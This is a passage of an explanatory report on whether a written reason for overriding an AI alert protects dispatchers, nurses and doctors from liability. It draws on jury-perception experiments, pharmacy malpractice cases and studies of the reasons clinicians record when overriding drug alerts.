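Dispatchers can also take the absence of an alert as advice to do less. Zicari asks whether they should be allowed to overrule a positive prediction as well as a negative one. Overruling a negative prediction means treating a call as a cardiac arrest when no alert has appeared. Copenhagen's dispatchers must have done this often, because the software missed 15% of arrests. Participants in the review reported that it missed more when the caller wasn't with the patient, didn't speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. Requiring dispatchers to explain why they sent a full response without an alert would discourage them from helping those callers in particular.

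## Whether a written reason protects the operator in court

Overriding a false alert seldom harms anyone, so a lawsuit about an override will usually involve an alert that was right. The patient's lawyer will begin with that fact, and the operator will want to explain why she disagreed. If the woman in the kitchen dies, the dispatcher may benefit from having entered "patient awake and talking" during the call. But if the husband says on the recording only that his wife's eyes are open, the entry may help his lawyer instead. Researchers have run several experiments on how people judge professionals who disagree with software, but the participants never learned of a written reason.

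### Doctors who accepted or rejected a dose

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a case in which chemotherapy harms a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and her doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions. Including everyone did not change the results.

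Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides whether care was good enough. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision. (The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

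| AI recommended | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The first two rows are closest to a sepsis or cardiac arrest alert, because such alerts prompt standard care. Rejecting the recommendation lowered the doctor's score by 1.90 points with Americans in 2020, but by only 0.71 points three years later. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the effect is less than half the size. In the newer samples, even rejecting the standard dose scored above the midpoint of 4. The comparison also exaggerates the risk to a nurse or dispatcher, because the doctor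 who rejects standard advice here gives five times the usual dose of a toxic drug, whereas a nurse who overrides a sepsis alert usually just keeps watching the patient.

The experiments don't support the prediction by Price and colleagues that a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care would be safe. In 2020, participants thought slightly better of the doctor who accepted the high dose, and in the later samples they rated the two choices about equally. A Seattle dispatcher who overrides a nurse-line prompt might therefore get little credit from jurors for following the ordinary procedure.

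The AI was wrong in the versions where the doctor accepted its recommendation and right in those where the doctor rejected it. Americans were thus more forgiving of a doctor who followed bad advice than of one who rejected good advice. An operator therefore has some reason to fear more blame for overriding a correct alert than for following a false one.

### Radiologists who missed what the software found

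Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University studied the effect of the alert itself. Their 2025 experiment in NEJM AI asked 1,334 adults whether a radiologist had met the duty of care to a patient. One group of 652 read about a missed brain bleed and another of 682 about a missed cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the information about the AI changed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

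| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Adding a correct flag to the brain bleed case raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes his explanation that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". If so, they should judge the radiologist less harshly once they learn how often AI errs. In the brain bleed case, the penalty disappeared when participants knew that half of the flags were false. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the share by only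 5.6 points, a drop that could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group.

Dispatchers might be able to cite an even higher error rate, because fewer than one in five of Copenhagen's alerts were correct. The share is usually lower still among alerts that dispatchers dispute, so a careful defence lawyer would ask for that figure too.

Only the employer or the maker can supply such figures, however, and only if someone has followed up the false alerts. Without them, a dispatcher who wrote an excellent reason may still face jurors who assume the software is almost never wrong. On the evidence so far, a report on the software's accuracy may be the most useful document in her defence.

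### A second reading

Bernstein's group next tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. The experiment appeared first as the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* and then in Nature Health in March 2026. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. A doctor then gave a drug that made the bleed worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

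In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI, then again with the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. After the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double-reading version. A rough calculation from these counts puts the true difference between 11 and 33 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says participants were "almost 50%" more likely to blame the radiologist after one reading, but the counts give 41%.

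The double reading brought blame back to roughly the 56.3% found in the earlier experiment's version without AI. Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that participants punished doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but that can't explain the result, because the radiologist rejected the flag in both versions. Two readings may have looked more thorough, or participants may have respected an opinion the radiologist had formed independently. The experiment didn't explore the reasons, and it changed both the number of readings and their order.

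A second reading is the closest thing in these studies to a written reason, since both suggest that somebody took the disagreement seriously. But a second reading is an additional check for the patient, while a note only reports a check. Participants also had no reason to doubt that the second reading took place, whereas a real radiologist would have to prove it, for example with a preliminary report time-stamped before the AI's result appeared.

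Virtual Radiologic, a remote radiology company, already has a procedure that could produce such proof. According to Carey, its software compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report only after the radiologist has signed it. If the two differ, a second radiologist arbitrates and may return the case, but the first decides whether to change the report. The procedure preserves a dated record of the radiologist's unaided opinion. It might also produce very damaging evidence against a radiologist who stood by a mistaken report after both the software and a colleague had questioned it.

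A dispatcher can't listen to a call twice while the patient is waiting. She could enter her own view before the alert appeared, but in Copenhagen the alerts typically came shortly before dispatchers reached a conclusion, so the centre would have to delay them. Asking one more question about breathing after the alert is probably the practical equivalent. It takes a few seconds, and the call recording preserves it automatically.

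Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that a second reading takes time but probably lowers a practice's liability. Baird warned that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI, since a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you", and that patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests.

### Blame for the hospital

Patients usually sue the organisation as well as the individual, or instead of them. In the first study of *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 299 people, nearly all in the UK, rated the hospital's responsibility for an injury caused by a doctor, an AI or both together. The average score was 4.67 for the doctor alone, 5.10 for the doctor with AI and 5.80 for the AI alone. Participants' stated likelihood of taking legal action rose in the same order, from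 4.23 to 4.82 and 5.46.

A second study, of 602 people, compared ways for doctors and AI to work together. Hospitals gained no significant protection when the doctor only lightly supervised the AI, or when the doctor reviewed a result the AI had produced. But when the doctor made an independent assessment and took the AI's input into account, the hospital's responsibility score fell to 4.87, almost the same as for a doctor alone (4.82), and complaints became less likely. The likelihood of legal action also fell, from 4.62 for AI alone to 4.09, but this might have been chance (P = 0.068).

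A nurse who approves a sepsis alert after a glance resembles the doctor who reviews a finished result, while one who goes to the bedside and decides for herself is closer to the doctor who makes an independent assessment. Hospitals therefore also have a reason to want notes that show independent judgment, whether the nurse followed the alert or overrode it. Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works, reports a suggestion that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative clinical process. That could backfire if the logs show staff approving nearly every alert within two seconds, because a patient's lawyer would compare the logs with the hospital's publicity.

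### The experiment nobody has run

These studies varied the advice, its accuracy or the way people worked, but none varied whether the professional had written down a reason. So nobody has shown that a written reason reduces blame for overriding a correct alert.

The test would be easy to run. Each participant could read one of four versions of the brain bleed case, in which the radiologist rejects the flag with no reason, a stock phrase such as "disagree with AI", a specific reason ("bright area has the density of calcium"), or a specific reason based on a misread measurement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in blame from 75% to 60%, the researchers would need about 150 people for each version, or 600 in all, which is fewer than half as many as took part in the NEJM AI study.

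A specific reason would probably help, because it shows that the radiologist looked at the area the AI had marked. A stock phrase might well do harm, because it would confirm that the radiologist knew about the warning but give no reason for rejecting it.

### From a questionnaire to a trial

Even a good result in that experiment would be only indirect evidence of how a jury would decide. Participants in all these studies judged alone after reading a short description. Real jurors hear an expert from each side and then argue with one another, which could shrink or enlarge the differences. If courts drew juries of 12 at random from people like those in the Nature Health study, a majority of jurors would initially side with the patient in about 94% of juries when the radiologist had read the scan once, and in about 47% when the radiologist had read it twice.

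Most claims settle, but Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict influences what the parties will accept. If the parties to a $1 million claim disagreed only about carelessness, and their lawyers treated the share of participants who voted for the plaintiff as the chance of winning, the claim would be worth about $750,000 after a single reading and $530,000 after a double one. Lawyers wouldn't rely that heavily on one online study, but an insurer deciding which workflow to recommend might.

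The studies are weaker evidence for England, where a judge decides a negligence claim without a jury. The German doctors are the nearest substitute for the experts the judge would hear, and they were more lenient than the laypeople in either country. But they all worked at four university hospitals and judged one unusual cancer case. No study included a dispatcher with a caller on the line, and jurors might make more allowance for someone who had only seconds to decide. Participants always knew that the patient had come to harm, so the studies can't show how people would have judged the same override before its result was known.

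### What the record can prove

In an actual case, lawyers will argue over documents. The software's log normally shows when the alert appeared and what the operator clicked. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images, so a flag can still be on record after the people involved have forgotten the scan.

A log alone may not prove that the operator saw the alert, but a compulsory reason does, since she can't explain rejecting an alert she hasn't seen. In an ordinary negligence claim this may change little, because the standard of care probably required her to look. It matters more under immunity laws like Michigan's, where liability depends on whether she showed a substantial lack of concern for the patient. Evidence that she saw a cardiac arrest warning and did nothing would help the husband's lawyer meet that test. But if she entered "patient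 speaking in full sentences" as her reason, the same record would make recklessness very hard to prove.

A reason is most persuasive when another person can check it and the operator wrote it before anybody knew the outcome. The note "Pulse 118, down to 92 after pain relief" meets both conditions. Claims often reach court years after the event, and judges distrust memories that old. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), an English dispute about investments, Mr Justice Leggatt advised judges in commercial cases to place little if any reliance on witnesses' recollections of conversations, and to work from documents and known facts. A nurse's memory of one patient on one night is unlikely to be more reliable.

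The same entry limits what the operator can say later. Suppose the dispatcher writes "breathing normally". At the trial she remembers that the husband sounded calmer and that his wife had opened her eyes, which were sensible grounds for thinking the wife had fainted. His lawyer plays the recording, in which nobody asks about breathing. The dispatcher's judgment was defensible, but the reason she wrote down was false, and the jury may doubt the rest of her evidence. If she had written nothing, her lawyer could have relied on everything in the call.

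How much a written reason protects the operator depends largely on what other record exists. The recording of a call already shows what a careful dispatcher asked, so a written reason adds little and risks contradicting the recording. But a ward nurse's examination and a psychiatrist's impression of a patient are recorded only in their notes. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about how they would defend AI-supported decisions in court. One raised the case of a suicide-risk tool that flags a patient whom the doctor has talked to and assessed differently. Unless the doctor notes what the patient said, the flag may be the only written record.

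The time of writing also matters, because electronic records usually store when an entry was typed, whatever time the entry gives. A reason that a nurse adds after the patient has gone to intensive care will look tailored to the outcome, even if it is true.

The patient's lawyer can normally obtain the patient's record, and even the federal Right to Override Act would let employers disclose override data in a malpractice case. American states often protect the deliberations of hospital committees that review the quality of care from disclosure. A hospital might argue that reasons it collects only to improve the software are part of such a review. That argument would be much weaker if the reasons also appeared in the patient's chart.

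All of this assumes that liability depends on the operator's care, but a hospital in Shenzhen has adopted a different rule for its AI-assisted ward. According to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*, a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation, or who skips the mandatory verification steps, is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, a panel reviews the case and may divide the liability. Read literally, the rule makes a clinician as liable for a well-reasoned override as for a careless one if the AI was right. A written reason would prove that the override took place but could not excuse it. The rule would therefore give clinicians a strong incentive to follow alerts they didn't believe.

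### When the record is missing

English courts can hold a gap in the evidence against the party that caused it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the estate of a man who had worked on the company's ships claimed that noise had damaged his hearing. The company had failed to measure the noise, in breach of its duty, so nobody could prove how loud the ships had been. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant who makes a claim hard to prove in this way risks adverse findings, and that the judge should treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

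*Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012) is closer to dispatch because it concerned a missing call log. The High Court treated *Keefe* as guidance on weighing evidence, with its force depending on the circumstances. The claimant still had to prove the claim. If an English ambulance service lost the log of a cardiac arrest alert, the judge might more readily accept the husband's account of the call, but he would still have to show that prompt compressions would probably have saved his wife.

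A reason that nobody wrote is different from a lost log. The company in *Keefe* had a duty to measure the noise, whereas a dispatcher may have no duty to record why she overrode an alert. An employer that makes reasons compulsory could change that. If its staff leave four in ten reason boxes empty, the patient's lawyer can ask why the one in this case is empty and cite the policy to argue that it should have been filled in. A court might answer that an internal policy doesn't create a legal duty, but the employer would still have been better off with no policy than with one it didn't enforce.

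American courts are generally less willing to penalise a party for never making a record, because their rules mostly concern evidence that was lost or destroyed. Since 2015, federal courts have been able to tell jurors to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if they find that the party who lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. State courts, which hear most malpractice claims, have their own rules, some of which are stricter on the party that lost the evidence. In either country, a service that deletes alert logs on a fixed schedule will look less suspicious than one that deletes them after a complaint.

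### Pharmacists who overrode warnings

For decades, American pharmacies have used software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, and lawsuits against them are the closest there are to precedents on overridden alerts. Pharmacists usually had no general duty to warn customers about a drug's risks, because that was the prescribing doctor's job. The software weakened this protection because its alerts were evidence of what the pharmacy knew.

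In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a man had a stroke after his pharmacy gave him a decongestant that interacts dangerously with the antidepressant he was taking. The pharmacy chain had advertised a computer system that detected such interactions. According to the claim, the system detected this one, but a technician overrode the warning. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that by adopting and advertising the system, the chain had taken on a duty to use it with reasonable care. A hospital that promoted its sepsis software to patients could face the same argument.

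The Illinois Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002) without relying on advertising. A woman with a recorded allergy to aspirin and related painkillers had a severe reaction to another drug of that kind. The pharmacy's system was designed to block such a prescription until someone overrode the warning. The court held that a pharmacy that knows of a customer's allergy, and knows that the drug is unsafe for people with that allergy, must warn either the customer or the doctor.

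The pharmacy's reason for the override had little effect on either decision, but such a reason partly determined the outcome of *Klasch v. Walgreen* (2011). A pharmacy's system flagged an antibiotic for a woman with a recorded allergy to sulfa drugs. By the pharmacy's account, an employee asked her about it, and she said she had taken the antibiotic before without trouble. The pharmacist then cleared the warning. She had a severe reaction and died. The Nevada Supreme Court held that a pharmacist who knows of a risk specific to the customer must take reasonable care to warn her or notify her doctor, and it sent the case back to the lower court.

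These cases apply only partly to AI alerts. A pharmacy's software matches a prescription against an allergy already on file, whereas a sepsis or cardiac arrest alert is an estimate that is often wrong. The pharmacist can also withhold the drug and call the doctor. All three courts decided only that the claim could go ahead, and none ruled that an override had been careless.

*Klasch* shows how a sincere reason can fall short. The pharmacy's best evidence was a conversation with a customer who could no longer confirm or deny it, so a dated note of her answer would have supported its account. But the pharmacy's duty was to warn her, and a note that recorded only a question and an answer might have given her family evidence that nobody had warned her.

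## What recorded reasons contain and other ways to ask for them

For about two decades, hospitals have shown doctors warnings as they order drugs, similar to those pharmacists see, and many ask for a reason when the doctor goes ahead anyway. The recorded reasons are the best available evidence of what people write when software asks them to explain an override.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

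By 2006 researchers had published override rates of between 49% and 96%, and the range has barely moved since. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about dangerous drug combinations and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). The paper is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when it was posted. The rate also includes alerts that nobody read, because closing the window creates the same log entry whether or not the doctor read the alert.

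*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of whether overrides were right. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against the patient's chart and published guidelines. The results varied a great deal with the type of alert.

| Alert about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
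|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug combinations | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Drugs and kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Reviewers within a study usually agreed with one another, but different studies used different criteria. Poly and colleagues list two American studies of outpatient alerts about drug combinations, both covering 2009 to 2011. Doctors overrode about 60% of the alerts in each study, but reviewers approved of 12% of the overrides in one and 68% in the other, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which sampled 496 overrides. An employer's estimate of how often its staff are right to reject alerts will therefore depend heavily on who sets the criteria.

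The share of appropriate overrides can also vary widely between types of alert within one hospital. Nanji and colleagues, whose work is in the same review, studied a 793-bed teaching hospital over three years. Clinicians there overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug combinations and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of all the overrides they examined to be appropriate, including 98% of those about duplicate drugs but only 2.2% of those about substituting a drug because of the patient's kidney function. Requiring a reason for every override would have produced a lot of paperwork about duplicate drugs, where reviewers found nearly all the overrides appropriate.

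In a study of intensive care, reviewers thought about four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be associated with an actual or potential injury from the drug.

### What the recorded reasons say

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected data from ten American health care organisations, where clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts about drug combinations in 2016. Eight of the organisations made reasons optional, and clinicians there left more than 60% of overrides unexplained. The other two required a reason, and clinicians there gave one for every override.

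Requiring clinicians to choose a reason from a menu doesn't seem to have made them override alerts less often. Clinicians overrode about 93% of alerts at the two organisations with compulsory reasons, compared with 90% at the other eight, though the comparison is rough because the alerts differed from place to place. The nearly blocking alert that Strom's group tested had a large effect because it was much more trouble to override.

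Clinicians gave two million reasons, and 78% were of three types: "will monitor or take precautions" (40%), "not clinically significant" (20%) and "benefit outweighs risk" (18%). Two-thirds of all the reasons came from one organisation, so these shares largely reflect its menu of reasons. But the pattern is common. In a 2023 hospital study, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 33% of the recorded reasons were "will monitor", 13% of overrides had no reason, and only 0.6% had a reason typed by the doctor.

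A doctor who enters "will monitor" promises to follow up but doesn't explain why the drug was worth the risk. At most of the organisations Wright and colleagues studied, the doctor had to leave the alert to order the monitoring test, so the promise was easy to forget. Some clinicians chose "defer to pharmacist", but the software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist.

Untrue reasons are harder to count, because "benefit outweighs risk" doesn't show whether the doctor weighed anything. About 85,000 of the reasons, or 4%, made no sense for a drug combination, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Seven of the ten organisations offered such irrelevant options, often because they used one list for every kind of alert. Some doctors evidently chose whichever option was nearest. At other hospitals that required a typed reason, doctors often entered a space or random characters.

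A doctor may also believe a reason that is wrong. Rehr and colleagues, another group in Poly's review, examined alerts that clinicians in six intensive care units had overridden with the reason "inaccurate warning". Reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 overrides of allergy alerts, but with none of the 15 overrides of drug-combination alerts.

### The comments that helped

Optional comments have been more useful than the menus. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues examined 120 alert rules at Partners HealthCare in Boston, each of which had received at least ten comments from clinicians. They found that 62 were broken and another 13 needed improvement. These 75 were more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

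One alert warned that a patient taking the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or hadn't had a recent test. Clinicians complained that the potassium result was normal or already on file. The researchers found that the rule misfired whenever the laboratory had entered text instead of a number, for example because the sample was spoiled. After a repair, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. A menu of reasons would have led the researchers to that fault only if its designer had already thought of it.

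The comments were useful even though they averaged only 25 characters. The researchers made a list of words and punctuation that signalled annoyance, so they didn't need to read every comment. Of the 20 rules with the highest share of annoyed comments, 16 turned out to be faulty. How often people commented on a rule didn't help identify faulty ones.

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mass General Brigham, formerly Partners, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center added a second channel for feedback on alerts. Every alert has links with a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face, through which staff can send the software team a comment. Between January 2019 and June 2022, clinicians left 623,270 comments when overriding alerts and only 2,639 through the links, but a larger share of the link comments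 pointed to changes that the alerts needed. When a mistake made one alert appear for every adult patient, complaints through the links reached the team within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the fault within four hours.

One of the hospital systems had eight sepsis alerts, and staff constantly complained that their patients weren't septic and that they couldn't see why the alerts had appeared. The team added text giving the risk factors, vital signs and test results behind each alert. The alerts appeared as often as before, but anecdotal evidence suggests that clinicians found them better. This fits Berz's view that people can reasonably answer an alert only if they can see what it is based on.

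### What this predicts for AI alerts

Staff will probably leave the reason for overriding an AI alert blank in most cases if giving one is optional, and enter one of a few stock phrases if it is compulsory. If most alerts are false, staff will override most of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the true ones.

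But the 80% override rate for drug alerts is a poor forecast of how often people will override AI alerts. A doctor who sees a drug alert has already placed the order, so nearly every drug alert conflicts with the doctor's decision. A sepsis or cardiac arrest alert may arrive before the operator has a view, or may confirm what she already suspects. In Copenhagen, dispatchers had already sent a full response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with a false alert.

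Faults are also easier to fix in rules than in trained models. The team at Partners could add a missing drug to a list, but the maker of the cardiac arrest software has no such simple fix for a complaint that it reacts to snoring. The maker might have to retrain the model on more such calls, which could make it worse at recognising real gasping. Rubins and colleagues left predictive models out of their study because neither hospital system yet collected comments on them in the same way.

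AI alerts about emergencies, however, are easier to mark as right or wrong than drug alerts. Reviewers usually judge a drug override against a guideline, and an override they call inappropriate may not have harmed the patient. After a cardiac arrest alert, the ambulance crew finds out whether the patient has a pulse. A dispatch centre that matched these findings to dispatchers' reasons for overriding alerts could learn which reasons to trust. Few of the drug studies could do this.

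### Six ways to ask

The menu at the moment of override is only one way to ask for reasons. Suppose a dispatcher takes 100 calls in a shift. At the rates in the invented dispatch centre, she would get about six alerts, follow two and override four. Suppose also that she needs 20 seconds to type a reason, 5 seconds to choose a code and 3 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question on the screen. A colleague who joins a call stays for a minute, and a supervisor needs five minutes to review a call. The table shows how much time each way of asking would take per shift.

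| Way of asking | Seconds during calls | Seconds after calls | What it teaches | Which way it tilts her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed reason for overrides only | 80 | 0 | Why she rejected alerts | Towards the alert |
| Typed reason for every alert | 120 | 0 | Why she followed them too | Neither way, if both take equal effort |
| Her own view before any alert | 300 | 0 | Whether the alert changed her mind | Towards her own view |
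| Code for every alert, text optional | 0 | 30 | How common each known fault is | Hardly at all |
| Review of one alert in ten | 0 | 180 (supervisor) | What she did on the call | Neither way, if it includes alerts she followed |
| Colleague joins each override | 240 (colleague) | 0 | Whether someone else agrees | Probably towards the alert |

The more effort it takes to give a reason for an override, the more the requirement pushes people to follow the alert. Choosing from a quick menu takes little effort, which may be why the hospitals with compulsory reasons still had high override rates, but it produces poor reasons. Requiring a thoughtful paragraph would produce better reasons but also put more pressure on the dispatcher to agree with the alert.

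In this example, a two-sided duty increases the work of recording reasons by half, but it can record deference, which none of the drug studies could measure. If the list of reasons for following an alert includes "followed despite own doubts", the centre could compare how often those alerts were right with how often the overridden ones were.

Asking operators for their own view before showing them the alert is the surest way to find out whether the alert changed it. It also resembles the double reading that made jurors more lenient towards radiologists. But it seems to make people stick to their view, right or wrong. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues reported an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was correct, and less likely to seek a colleague's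 opinion when they disagreed with it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found in 2021 that designs that made people think before seeing an AI's suggestion reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, though participants liked these designs least.

A dispatcher can't know in advance which calls will produce an alert, so she has to record a view on all 100. The software could save her time by asking "Is the patient breathing normally?" only when it is about to raise an alert, but dispatchers would soon learn to treat the question as the alert.

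Coded reasons are useful only if the list of codes is well chosen. Wright and colleagues recommend short lists that fit the alert, but one organisation they studied offered 100 options. A dispatch centre might need only five or six codes, with a text field for anything else. Few people would use the field, but in Boston a few angry comments were enough to find broken rules.

Reviewing a random sample asks nothing of the dispatcher and relies on the recording, which can't contain a stock phrase. It finds common faults quickly. If a dispatcher asked nothing about breathing in one out of five of her overrides, a random 15 of them would include at least one such call 96% of the time:

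1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

If she did so in only one override out of 20, the chance would be 54%, so the supervisor would need more calls or more time. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* suggests that an employer would gain little by reviewing only the people who override most. The 25 doctors who most often overrode kidney alerts rejected 95% of them, but reviewers thought their overrides only slightly less appropriate than other doctors'.

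A colleague's check can help the patient during the call, but it is the hardest design to staff. Berz considers it most useful when the software indicates low confidence or high risk, and warns that a second opinion can introduce its own subjectivity. A colleague who knows that the software has flagged a cardiac arrest may defer to it as readily as the dispatcher would. The centre could instead have her listen for breathing without telling her what the software or the dispatcher had concluded.

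### One shift under two designs

Suppose the centre requires dispatchers to type a reason for overriding an alert before it will close. On the first call where a dispatcher overrides one, a man says his father has fainted and is now sitting up. She types "patient conscious, sitting up" while he waits. She does much the same on three more calls, spending a total of 80 seconds typing while callers are on the line. At the end of the shift, the record contains four true statements about the calls where she overrode the alert and nothing about the two alerts she followed.

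At the hypothetical dispatch centre, about 3 of every 43 overrides reject a correct alert. So roughly once every four shifts, the dispatcher spends 20 seconds typing her reason for an override while a patient's heart has stopped.

Now suppose the centre tells her to ask one more question whenever she disagrees with an alert and, after the call, to enter a code for every alert. The four questions take about 40 seconds during calls, at 10 seconds each, and the six codes take 30 seconds afterwards. The total is 70 seconds instead of 80, and the callers' answers give her four more chances to notice a mistake.

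The second design also has drawbacks. Entering each code delays the next caller by 5 seconds unless the dispatcher does it later, when she may have forgotten the call. Someone would have to listen to a few of the recordings to check whether she asked the extra questions. Reviewing one alert in ten would take another three minutes of a supervisor's time per shift.

The nurse with the feverish patient has no recording to fall back on, so the case for a written reason is stronger. A short note such as "pulse settled after pain relief, recheck at 4" helps whoever looks after him next, while a code alone would tell them very little. She would probably have to write most of the note anyway.

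### Who reads the record

What people write also depends on how they expect it to be used. Wright and colleagues list four reasons why hospitals collect explanations: to document, in case of a malpractice claim, that the doctor knew of the danger; to inform colleagues such as the pharmacist; to make doctors justify themselves; and to improve the alerts. These purposes call for different entries, but most systems use one box for all of them.

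Staff have good reason to be blunt when the people reading their comments can fix the software. One doctor in Boston responded to an alert with "you are stupid". The alert had wrongly recommended a type of heart drug that the patient was already taking, because the rule's list of those drugs omitted his. The comment helped the software team, but few doctors would write it if they expected a lawyer to read it aloud.

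A record kept for training is most useful when the dispatcher admits doubt in it. If she wrote "Could not tell whether he was gasping", a trainer would know what to work on, and the centre could play the recording of the call to new staff. She will write it only if she trusts that her manager won't use it against her at her next review.

If managers use recorded reasons for discipline, dispatchers will learn which entries go unquestioned. "Confirmed normal breathing" might soon appear on most overrides, whether or not the dispatcher had asked about breathing. The centre's statistics would then show an improvement in checking even if dispatchers were checking no more than before, and the error could be found only by listening to the call recordings.

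The risk of litigation encourages a different kind of caution. A doctor who chooses "aware of interaction" shows that she saw the alert, which might help her legally. But "will monitor" can be worse than a blank if she then orders no test, because it shows that she knew one was needed. The safest entries state a fact about the patient that was true at the time. These are also useful to colleagues, but they seldom identify what is wrong with the software.

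Separate channels would therefore make sense. At the two hospital systems with feedback links, override comments stay in the health record, where most users can see them, while comments sent through the links go to a separate database for the software team. But staff used the override box 236 times as often as the links, so a hospital that relied on the links alone would hear from very few people.

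### What protected incident reporting suggests

Health care has long tried to get honest accounts of mistakes by promising not to punish the people who give them. Since 2004, Danish law has required health professionals to report adverse events and has barred employers, regulators and criminal courts from punishing them as a result of the report. The protection doesn't cover the mistake itself, so Copenhagen's managers could presumably still act on a careless override if they learned of it from the recording or a family's complaint.

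Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, reports that a hospital prepares for an approved patient safety organisation are confidential, and courts can rarely order their disclosure. The Act does not protect the patient's medical record, so the patient's lawyer could still obtain a reason written in the chart, but might not be able to obtain a candid comment that the hospital collected separately for such an organisation.

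Some evidence suggests that people report more when they feel safe. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units found more recorded drug errors in units with approachable managers, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit mistakes. A low number of reported errors can therefore mean that staff are afraid to report them.

Protection alone does not produce complete records, however. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had picked up only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Administrators said the main reason was that staff hadn't recognised the events as reportable, rather than fear. Dispatchers who override alerts would have the same problem, because they seldom hear what happened to the patient. A centre that wanted reports of mistaken overrides would first have to tell its dispatchers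 which ones were mistaken.

Incident reports would also leave out the correct overrides, so a centre would still need codes or a random sample. Protecting the reports also disadvantages patients and their families. The husband whose wife died could obtain the recording and the dispatcher's code, but perhaps not the dispatcher's later admission that she had mistaken gasping for breathing, even though that would answer his question most fully.

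In the United States, the protection might not cover every dispatcher, because the 2005 Act applies to health care providers. A fire department that runs ambulances probably counts as one, but a call centre run by a county sheriff may not, and its dispatchers' most honest comments could then be used in court.
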